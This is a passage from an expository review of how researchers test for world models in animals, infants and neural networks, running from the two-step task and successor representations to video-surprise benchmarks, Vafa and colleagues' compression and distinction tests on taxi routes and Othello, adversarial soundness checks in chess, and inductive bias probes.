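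In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues developed a version for people, called the two-step task. On each turn a person chooses left or right. Left leads to a red state 70 percent of the time and a blue state 30 percent of the time, and the odds are reversed for right. The person then makes another choice, which may win money.

Suppose somebody chooses left, lands in the blue state by the less likely route, and wins. A habit-learner should choose left again, because left came before a win. A model-builder should be more inclined to choose right, which is the better way to reach blue. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model-builder's calculation as

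value(first choice) = Σ P(state | first choice) × value of the best option in that state.

If the best option in each state was worth 0.4, and the win raised the blue state's to 0.6, then left is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54.

Daw and his colleagues found that people's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns. A possible alternative to model-building is the rule "after a win by the unlikely route, switch", which a person or a network could learn over hundreds of turns without calculating anything. Changing the transition probabilities partway through would distinguish the two. If left began to lead to blue 70 percent of the time, a rule-follower would have to relearn the rule, whereas a model-builder would only have to update two numbers.

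### Changed rewards and changed transitions

There is also a learner that falls between a habit-learner and a model-builder. For each state, it stores how often it expects to visit every other state in the future, usually giving less weight to later visits. Researchers call this the successor representation. In *Reward Bases*, the value of a state x comes from multiplying the expected visits by the rewards:

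V(x) = Σ M(x, y) × r(y),

where M(x, y) is the expected number of visits to state y after starting in x, and r(y) is the reward there. If a reward changes, the learner can put the new figure into the formula and has the correct values at once. But M summarises whole journeys, so it does not show which single step led where.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that exposes this weakness. People see two sequences of three pictures. The sequence A1, A2, A3 ends with 10 points, and B1, B2, B3 ends with 1 point. Next they see only the later parts of the sequences, starting from A2 and B2. In reward revaluation, the pictures stay in order but the rewards are swapped, so A3 now earns 1 point and B3 earns 10. In transition revaluation, the final pictures are swapped, so A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3, while each picture keeps its original reward. Finally, people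 choose between starting at A1 and starting at B1, which is the better choice after either change.

If we ignore the lower weight on later visits, the learner with stored visits begins with M(A1, A3) = 1 and M(A1, B3) = 0, so V(A1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10. After the rewards are swapped, V(A1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1, which is correct. After the transitions change, the learner can correct the expected visits stored for A2, because it has just been there. But it has not returned to A1, so M(A1, A3) is still 1 and V(A1) is still 10.

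| What the learner stores | Values of A1 and B1 at first | After rewards change | After transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the value of each start | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Expected future visits, and rewards | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Single transitions, and rewards | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

The learner in the last row joins the old step from A1 to A2 to the new step from A2 to B3. This is the best evidence of a model in any of the animal and human tests so far, because it requires a combination the learner has never experienced. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains that stored visits can produce flexible, apparently model-based choices through much the same learning mechanism that produces habits. Outcome devaluation changes only a reward, so a learner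 with stored visits can pass that test. Such a learner could also show latent learning, which *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models in this way.

*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites a 2017 study by Ida Momennejad and colleagues as a demonstration that people have difficulty when transitions change. Participants in that study adjusted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but less well to changes in transitions. They seem to have combined stored visits with a fuller model, but they could also have used only a model and learned new transitions more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which tested 130 low-risk drinkers on similar tasks, also simulated a model-builder that learns this way. After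 each experience, it moved 90 percent of the way to a new reward but only 30 percent of the way to a new transition.

In our example, after one look at the changed sequences, this slow model-builder's value for A1 would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and its value for B1 would be 3.7, so it would make the same mistake as the learner with stored visits. After two looks, the values would be about 5.4 and 5.6, and it would choose correctly. The learner with stored visits would keep choosing A1 however often it saw the later part of the sequence, unless it returned to A1 or replayed the earlier step from memory. A tester can distinguish the two learners by varying the number of looks.

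### Maps in language models

In 2023 Momennejad and colleagues published CogEval, which gave eight language models written versions of shortcut, detour and revaluation problems. The models managed some simple layouts, but on others they proposed steps that did not exist or went round in circles. Those models, which included GPT-4, are long out of date, so we can infer little from their failures about what current models can do.

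Success on problems like these would also be hard to interpret. The prompt describes every transition, so a transformer can reread the early steps, while the people in the revaluation experiments had to remember them. A correct answer shows that the network can reason from a description, but not that it built a model of the environment during training. Tolman's maze and the two-step task are widely described in print, so a test needs new layouts with arbitrary names. To make the test more like the human one, researchers could train a network on the full sequences, train it further on only the changed later parts, and then ask about the starts without including any of the sequences in the prompt.

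In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, on grid mazes. One network learned to predict the steps of random walks, while others learned to produce the shortest route to a goal. The researchers intervened on the networks' internal activity and found that the random-walk network combined its information about location into something like coordinates. By its middle layers, it no longer depended on the record of past directions. The goal-trained networks depended on that record in every layer, as we would expect if they had learned a rule tied to the path.

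Latent learning gives some reason to expect this difference, since the rats that Tolman and Honzik fed only later also seem to have learned the layout while they had no goal. The difference suggests that a tester should find out what a network's training rewarded, because good routes alone would not distinguish the two kinds of network. These networks are much smaller than current language models and learned only about grids, so the result is better evidence about the effect of training than about what large models contain.

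### Infants and impossible events

Violation-of-expectation tests measure how long infants look at a possible event and at an impossible one. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, while in the impossible event it swung all the way over, as if the box were no longer there.

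Infants should look longer at the impossible event if they have a model in which hidden objects persist, but longer at the possible one if they merely respond to new sights, because they had already seen the screen's full swing many times. They looked longer at the impossible event. They might have preferred the full swing simply because it contained more movement, but the preference did not appear in a control where the box stood beside the screen, out of its way.

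### Measuring surprise in a network

A network has no gaze to measure, so researchers use its prediction error. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. One part of V-JEPA, the encoder, turns frames into lists of numbers that represent their content. Another part, the predictor, learns to fill in the representation of hidden parts of a video. After training, the researchers gave it the first few frames of a clip, had it predict the representation of the following frames, and compared this with the encoder's representation of what actually followed:

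surpriseₜ = Σ | predicted representation − actual representation |,

with the sum running over all the numbers in the representation. They repeated this along the video and took the average. The network passes if its average error is higher for the impossible video in a matched pair, so guessing gives 50 percent.

The possible and impossible videos must be matched because a busy scene is harder to predict than a quiet one, whether or not it obeys the laws of physics. In one pair, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again in only one of the videos. Without any training on the benchmarks, V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab.

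Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so any score above 50 percent had to come from superficial differences between the videos or from chance. They scored close to 50 percent on IntPhys but 58 percent on GRASP's questions about whether objects need support. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98 percent on those questions, so superficial differences explain little of its success there. But the smaller V-JEPA did not do significantly better than the untrained networks on color constancy, solidity and collision in GRASP.

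The score may also depend on the test's settings. For each physical property, the researchers reported results at the context length (the number of frames the network sees before predicting) that gave the best score. They found that using one length throughout had only a minor effect on V-JEPA. But *Time-JEPA* (2026), which used two frames of context for all 2,048 of its GRASP pairs, reports only 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA. Its own network, which also learned from physical time series, scored 57.8 percent, about two points better than a control with further training on video alone. The two studies may have used different versions of V-JEPA, but a score that is 66 percent in one study and close to chance in another is not yet solid evidence. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that the surprise test works best for V-JEPA 2, a later version, with representations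 from the encoder's middle layers, so the choice of layer should also be fixed in advance.

### A harder benchmark

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one example, a ball rolls down a path, with or without bricks in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Changing course is possible only when there are bricks, and rolling straight on only when there are none. A network whose error is always higher when the ball changes course would be right without the bricks and wrong with them, so it would score 50 percent. The researchers also released 344 videos without labels to keep the answers out of training data.

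| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, unlabelled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's fall from 98 percent on the simpler scenes to 54 percent on IntPhys 2 means that its earlier success did not reflect a general model of how objects behave. It may still have a model that works over short periods. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, and the IntPhys 2 videos last about ten, so it may fail on some of them because the object is no longer in the frames it is processing, rather than because it lacks a model of physics. The score for Gemini, a language model that answered questions about the videos, does not apply to its several successors.

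More video does not seem to be enough for a network to learn intuitive physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA network on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children. It scored 50 percent on IntPhys 2, and a V-JEPA 2 network trained on more than a million hours scored 52 percent. The error curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, so small fluctuations could decide which video had the higher average error.

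Networks do much better over short intervals. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from children's cameras to predict a frame less than half a second ahead. Both this network and V-JEPA 2 scored close to 100 percent on most categories of a test in which a hand pushes or lifts objects. But the scoring was generous, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. The test also did not cover hidden objects, the subject of the drawbridge experiment.

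### What the prediction error responds to

A network's prediction error may be high for reasons unrelated to physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that its network, also called LeWorldModel, had higher error when objects suddenly jumped to another place than when the same scenes ran normally. A network that has built a model of its world should show this, but so should one that responds to any abrupt change in the picture. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that changing the color of objects also raised LeWorldModel's error, though the objects' positions stayed the same. They point out that a sudden change of color can itself be a physical violation, so changing the color throughout the video is a better control.

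Their most informative experiment, on V-JEPA 2, used a falling ball. Half the scenes had a solid platform below the ball, and the other half had a gap. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only over the platform, and falling further is possible only over the gap. If the network's prediction error measures physical surprise, it should be higher when the ball falls through the platform or stops in mid-air. If the network merely finds stopping harder to predict, its error should be higher for stopping with or without the platform.

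Across 256 arrangements of the scene, the average error was higher for stopping in both settings. Anyone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the network detected impossible events. Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to choose an error cut-off, and classified every video above it as impossible. The classification was correct 81 percent of the time over the gap but only 27 percent over the platform, and it labelled about 69 percent of the possible videos impossible. The experiment covers only one kind of scene, but in that scene a network with a model of its world would make the opposite prediction from one that simply responds to motion.

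On another set of videos, the researchers replaced each clip with a single frame repeated throughout. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher on these videos than on the original clips, even though nothing in them moves and so nothing breaks a physical law. Tinting an entire clip lowered the error.

A network that scores poorly on a surprise test may still contain information about whether an event is possible. Hristov and colleagues trained a probe on V-JEPA 2's representations of some IntPhys 2 scenes, and on other scenes it separated possible from impossible events 58 percent of the time. Probes trained on simple statistics such as average color scored about 50 percent. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on a range of video networks scored between roughly 55 and 68 percent on IntPhys 2. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the researchers altered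 the videos as a control. The best probe on V-JEPA 2 lost about 24 percentage points when they shuffled the frames and about 61 when they supplied only one frame, so it relied on how the scene changed over time and not just on how it looked.

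## Testing whether the network treats different routes to the same state alike

Two people who reach the same street corner by different routes have exactly the same routes open to them from there. If they reach different corners, some set of directions will usually work for one of them but not the other. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues built a test for world models on these two observations. It checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state, and different continuations after routes to different states.

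The test needs only the network's predictions, but the tester must know all the rules of the world. In a board game or a street grid, a tester can work out exactly which continuations are legal. Nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video, which is one reason prediction errors on videos are hard to interpret.

### States and their possible futures

The test applies to worlds that work like a deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine with a finite list of states, a starting state, a finite set of inputs, and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. An illegal input leads to a reject state that the machine can never leave. The five-cell strip is such a machine, with its cells as the states and its three moves as the inputs.

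The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, lets a tester define states by which continuations are legal from them. If the same continuations are legal after two sequences, the sequences lead to the same state in the smallest automaton that describes the world. If some continuation is legal after only one of them, as with cells 2 and 3 of the strip, they lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both states the interior, which may include most continuations. The boundary consists of the continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, each ending at the first move that is illegal from the second state. On the strip, "left, left" is on the boundary between cells 3 and 2, but "left, left, right" is not, because its first two moves already separate the cells.

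### Compression and distinction

A network passes the compression test if it allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. It passes the distinction test if, when two sequences lead to different states, it correctly identifies which continuations are allowed after one but not the other.

Networks that predict tokens give every token at least a tiny probability, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as allowing a continuation. Vafa and colleagues set a threshold, ε, usually 0.01. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above ε. The continuations that it accepts after the first sequence but not the second, again cut off at the move that separates them, form the network's own boundary. Two scores compare this with the true boundary:

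recall = true boundary continuations that the network separates / all true boundary continuations

precision = network boundary continuations that really separate the states / all network boundary continuations.

For example, suppose one string brings the token to cell 3 and another brings it to cell 2, and the tester considers continuations of up to three moves. The true boundary contains "left, left", "stay, left, left" and "left, stay, left". If a network accepts the first two only after the cell 3 string and rejects the third after both strings, its recall is 2/3. If it also accepts "right, right" and "right, stay" after the cell 3 string but wrongly rejects them after the cell 2 string, its own boundary has four continuations, two of which are correct, so its precision is 1/2.

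In the compression test, the true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the network treats the two sequences alike and 0 if it distinguishes between them at all.

The program that plays the modified Connect-4 without looking at the board shows why these scores are useful. Its moves are almost always legal, but it accepts every continuation on every board, so its recall is zero for every pair of different boards. Recall counts only boundary continuations, so the many continuations that are legal on both boards cannot raise it. The program would still get a perfect compression score, because it treats all sequences alike. A tester therefore has to report both compression and distinction.

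### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to networks that had learned to predict taxi routes. They took pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan from New York's taxi records and generated the routes in three ways. One set used the shortest paths. Another used the shortest paths after random delays were added to the streets to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks. Each training sequence contained the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker.

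The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state is the current intersection together with the destination, so there are about 21 million states. For each compression question, the researchers chose a random state and two routes of equal length that led to it. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route, and the pair failed if the network rejected any turn in those continuations after the other route.

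| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The networks were excellent by ordinary standards. Their next turns were almost always legal, and 97 percent of the routes that the shortest-path network produced were the shortest. But this network usually failed to treat two routes to the same state alike, and it missed most of the differences between states. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests, which check whether a network treats routes to the same state alike. That network scored 100 percent on compression when the researchers checked only one-move continuations,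 so a tester who checked only those would have missed the problem.

Comparing the networks doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of route they were trained on. The random-walk training set contained 4.7 billion tokens and the shortest-path set 120 million, and the random-walk network had about 17 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers).

#### The reconstructed map

To see what kind of map would fit the random-walk network's routes, the researchers had it generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of points and drew a map from them. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever it could. When the network made an illegal turn, the algorithm added a street that made as many of the following turns legal as possible. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

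A few errors in the routes might produce a strange map even if the network's own map were sound. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, so that the same proportion of routes contained an error. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, which rules out scattered copying errors as the explanation. But the network might still have a good map and sometimes lose track of its position, because the control did not reproduce the errors this would cause. The network would continue giving directions from the wrong intersection, and the algorithm would have to add a nonexistent street to get there.

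#### Detours

A driver with a map can recover from a wrong turn, but one who has only memorised good routes may not. Vafa and colleagues therefore replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal turns, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Chance of a random detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
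| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The table gives the share of routes that were valid. The fall from 0.99 to 0.69 is more serious than it looks, because most routes would have contained no detour. The shortest-path routes held out for testing averaged about 39 turns, so at a 1 percent detour rate roughly 1 − 0.99³⁹, or 32 percent, would contain one. A fall of 30 percentage points therefore suggests that hardly any route with a detour was valid. The random-walk network did far better, but its training had included many roundabout routes, so detours were closer to what it had been trained on.

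### Othello games and seating puzzles

The researchers found a similar contrast between two networks trained on Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games of legal moves. Different openings in Othello can lead to the same board, so the compression test works as it does for taxi routes.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
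|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These two networks had scored similarly on next-move tests and on probes for the state of the board. The synthetic network's scores also show that a network can pass the compression test, so the low taxi scores are not simply due to the test being impossible to pass.

The researchers then tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Here the state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" leave the same two arrangements, with A in the middle. A model that tracks the state should therefore give the same answer to "Could B be in seat 1?" after either statement.

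GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 (110B), and the best recall was 0.57. To pass the compression test, a model had to give matching pairs of answers on all five further statements. A model that judged each statement correctly 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, would give matching answers about 73 percent of the time and pass with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. GPT-4 could therefore have scored 0.21 while judging the large majority of statements correctly.

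These models are several generations old, and more recent tests of language models have used other methods. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o to reconstruct chessboards, then compared the continuations legal on the reconstructed boards with those legal on the true ones. The reconstructions got worse as games went on, while the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one.

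*Grid-Bench* (2026) gives models a small grid world and a list of events, and has them predict the complete resulting state. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 95 percent after one event to 13 percent after 64. A small error rate per event could produce this decline. A model that handled each event correctly 97 percent of the time, and never recovered from a mistake, would be right after 64 events about 14 percent of the time (0.97⁶⁴). The result is therefore stronger evidence against reliable tracking over long histories than against any tracking at all.

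### The threshold, and the difference between illegal and unlikely

The taxi scores depend on ε, the probability above which a turn counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on the random-walk network with other thresholds and a smaller sample than in the main experiment.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
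| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts nearly everything, so its scores resemble those of the Connect-4 program. The researchers concluded that all their networks had incoherent world models at every threshold. No threshold gives perfect scores, but 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 suggest much less incoherence than 0.16 does. Their conclusion is firmer for the shortest-path network, because its distinction recall never rose above 0.29 at these thresholds.

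A threshold also fails to separate illegal moves from unlikely ones. A network trained on shortest paths should give a legal but pointless turn a very low probability, because drivers in its data never make such turns. The test then counts the turn as rejected, even if the network represents the street correctly. Compression has a related problem when the data come from people. Two openings that lead to the same board may be typical of players of different strength, so a good predictor of human games would give different probabilities to the moves that follow.

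The detour test avoids most of this difficulty because it is based on the turns the network chooses. A network that merely assigned detours a low probability could still choose a legal turn after one. The shortest-path and championship networks usually made an illegal turn or move before the route or game ended, so the researchers' choice of threshold cannot explain all of their poor scores.

### Searching for a sequence that produces an illegal move

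Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, do without a threshold by looking only at the move a network chooses. They call a network sound if its choice is legal after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation:

for every legal sequence s with at least one legal next move, m(s) ∈ W(s),

where m(s) is the network's choice and W(s) is the set of legal next moves. A single counterexample is enough to refute soundness. The definition doesn't require the network to allow every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity left this out because earlier theoretical work had shown that a learner cannot be guaranteed to recover a language exactly from examples alone, whereas a sound learner is possible under reasonable assumptions.

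An adversary searches for the network's errors by playing White against it in chess. On each turn, it chooses the legal move after which the network would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The adversary wins if the network makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods, and tested each from 1,000 openings. None was sound. The table shows the share of games in which two of the networks, both trained by ordinary next-token prediction, made an error.

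| Network and opening | Legal moves in ordinary games | Errors against random moves | Errors against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games, familiar opening | 99.86% | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games, familiar opening | 99.85% | 11% | about 39% |
| 16 million human games, 60 random opening moves | – | 50% | 86% |

The two networks were almost equally good in ordinary games, but the adversary beat one of them far more often. The network trained on human games looked much sounder until random opening moves led it away from the positions people usually reach. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it kept to a narrow range of good moves and so rarely reached a position that would expose its errors.

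The search mattered a great deal. Adversarial detours, the version of Vafa and colleagues' test that forces the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, produced errors in only 52 percent of games against the random-game network, fewer than random moves did. Adversarial detours are therefore a less severe test than their name suggests.

Some of the adversary's wins are weaker evidence than others. About half of its wins against the random-game network came from a false prediction that the game was over. For human games, the data partly explains this kind of error, because 70 percent of the games in that collection ended early, usually through resignation. Many of the networks also failed once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. Those failures would not count against a claim that the network has a model covering games of up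 to 150 moves.

Soundness is also an odd standard for having a model. The network that always chooses "stay" on the five-cell strip would be sound without having a model of the strip. A network with a good model might still make one error in a million positions, and an adversary that searched long enough might find it. A counterexample refutes soundness, but it is only weak evidence that the network has no model. It is more informative to measure how often the network makes errors and how far from familiar positions the adversary had to go to produce them.

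### No model, or a flawed one

Part of the taxi networks' failure came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network on the same random walks but went through the data six times instead of once. It scored 0.65 on compression, compared with 0.50 in the original study. When random detours replaced three quarters of its turns, 85 percent of its routes were valid, compared with 74 percent in the original study.

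They then trained the network both to predict the next token and to produce internal states from which a small helper network could predict its next internal state. An ordinary transformer can always look back at the whole route, so training on next tokens alone puts little pressure on it to keep a compact record of where it is. The extra task was meant to add that pressure. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of routes with detours that were valid rose to 95 percent.

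The two measures did not always rise and fall together. One of the other training methods tested scored only 0.32 on compression, but 87 percent of its routes stayed valid with detours, slightly more than with ordinary training. Training the network to predict several tokens ahead also gave 95 percent on detours, with no gain in compression. A low compression score is not a reliable sign that a network will go wrong when conditions change. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens ahead did improve compression on the taxi data.

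Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined why the original random-walk network failed. For 146 compression pairs, they used the network's internal activity at the end of each route to read which location it represented. That location was the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. So the network represented the two routes as ending at the same place, and the failures arose later, during the continuations.

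To check this, they fixed two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. A more distant destination makes the continuations longer without changing either route to the intersection.

| Distance to destination (moves) | Typical continuation (moves) | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
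| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The researchers could read the correct intersection after both routes in 419 of 420 cases across all distances. If the compression score measured only whether the network recognised the shared state, it should have stayed about the same, but it fell from nearly perfect to very poor as illegal moves became more common.

The scoring makes this worse. Thirty continuations of 85 moves give 2,550 chances for a mismatch. If each move independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mismatch, a pair would pass only about 8 percent of the time. The moves are not really independent, since many continuations share their first moves, but the test still turns small error rates into high failure rates.

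Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal moves to the network losing track of its location, especially when it has already travelled far and still has a long way to go. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of its training data. When they strengthened the network's representation of the correct intersection after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success with adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 percent. This supports their explanation, but compression was still well short of 1, so the intervention did not fully solve the problem.

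The random-walk network, then, is better described as having a good map that it uses unreliably. The networks trained on shortest paths seem different. Beckmann and colleagues could read the location reliably at only 13 percent of intersections for the shortest-path network and 17 percent for the noisy shortest-path network, compared with more than 99 percent for the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues read the location correctly more than 90 percent of the time in all three, so the two studies disagree about how much the weaker networks represent. But unlike the random-walk network, the weaker networks also did badly on distinction, and their performance collapsed after a few detours.

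A tester who gets a low compression score can look for the same pattern without examining the network's internals. If the score is high for short continuations and falls steadily as they get longer, the network may identify the state at first but fail to keep track of it. If the score is low even for short continuations that distinguish nearby states, a flawed or missing model is more likely. Measuring distinction recall on the same states helps to rule out a network that passes only because it treats all states alike.

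### Worlds without a known list of states

All these tests require knowing the true states, or at least the legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity's method needs only a program that lists the legal continuations of a sequence, so it also works for worlds too complicated for a finite automaton to describe. But the method still requires exact rules, which exist for chess but not for most of what people write about.

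Researchers have also made this comparison using other kinds of output and internal activity. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares which neurons are active after two prompts, dividing the number active after both by the number active after either. This ratio should be high if the prompts lead to the same state and low if they lead to different ones. The paper concludes that a transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps had recovered the automaton.

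*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) replaces the state with the user's intent. Prompts with the same intent should produce the same distribution of answers, and prompts with different intents should produce different ones. This test needs no automaton, but somebody has to decide which prompts share an intent. For routes through Manhattan, a tester can use the map to check whether two of them end at the same corner. When two prompts judged to share an intent get different answers, the network may have missed that they mean the same thing, or it may have picked up a difference in meaning that the tester overlooked.

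## Testing what the network learns next from a few examples

Second routes and detours test a network on the task it trained for, but a model should also make new tasks easier to learn. Suppose a bell rings in some cells of the five-cell strip. Someone who knows which cell the token is in can learn where the bell rings from a few examples, because there are only five facts to learn, whereas knowing only which moves tend to follow which would mean starting almost from scratch.

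Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2025. A few examples are always consistent with many functions, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to choose among them. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well when averaged over every function that could have produced the data, so a learner that does well on some problems must favour some functions over others. A network that has a particular world model should favour functions of that model's states. A related 2022 paper, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, proposed judging a network's internal representations by how much inductive bias they provide for a task.

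### The inductive bias probe

For the strip, the tester tosses a coin for each cell to decide whether its output is 0 or 1. The tester then labels 100 strings of moves with the outputs of the cells they lead to, fine-tunes a copy of the network on them, and records what it predicts for new strings. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network each time. They then compared the predictions for pairs of strings, using two scores:

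R-IB = P(same output | same state)

D-IB = P(different outputs | different states).

R-IB measures the network's inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB measures its inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither score is enough by itself. As with compression and distinction, a network that treats all strings alike gets 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. A network that guesses at random should have an R-IB near 0 and a D-IB near 1. Its D-IB is high because the outputs come from coin tosses, so even an ideal learner gives two different cells different outputs only half the time, and random answers differ just as often.

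Neither score depends on whether the outputs are correct. In a game like Othello, many boards never appear among the 100 labelled examples, so the examples do not determine the correct outputs for those boards. A network that has a model of the board should still give the same output for two sequences of moves that lead to the same unlabelled board.

### Results on the strip and in Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that also keep a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole sequence. They also ran the probe on untrained copies, which started from random weights and saw only the small labelled datasets. Each entry below gives the untrained score, then the score after training on next-token prediction.

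| Network | Strip, R-IB | Strip, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

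On the strip, training on next-token prediction raised R-IB for every kind of network and D-IB for all but the transformer. The networks had therefore learned something about position that helped with the new tasks, though none came close to a perfect score on both measures. They did worse as the strip grew from two cells to five. The transformer had the lowest R-IB of the trained networks, perhaps because it does not have to keep a running summary.

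The Othello scores are harder to interpret. The untrained transformer did slightly better than the trained one on R-IB and much better on D-IB. It had never seen a game, so its scores cannot be due to a model of Othello and must come from some feature of the test. The researchers used 210 openings that all contained the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network could not tell the complete openings apart just by which squares the players had used. But the test also included the beginnings of these openings, and many of those differ in which squares the players had used. A network that ignored move order might still do fairly well on these beginnings.

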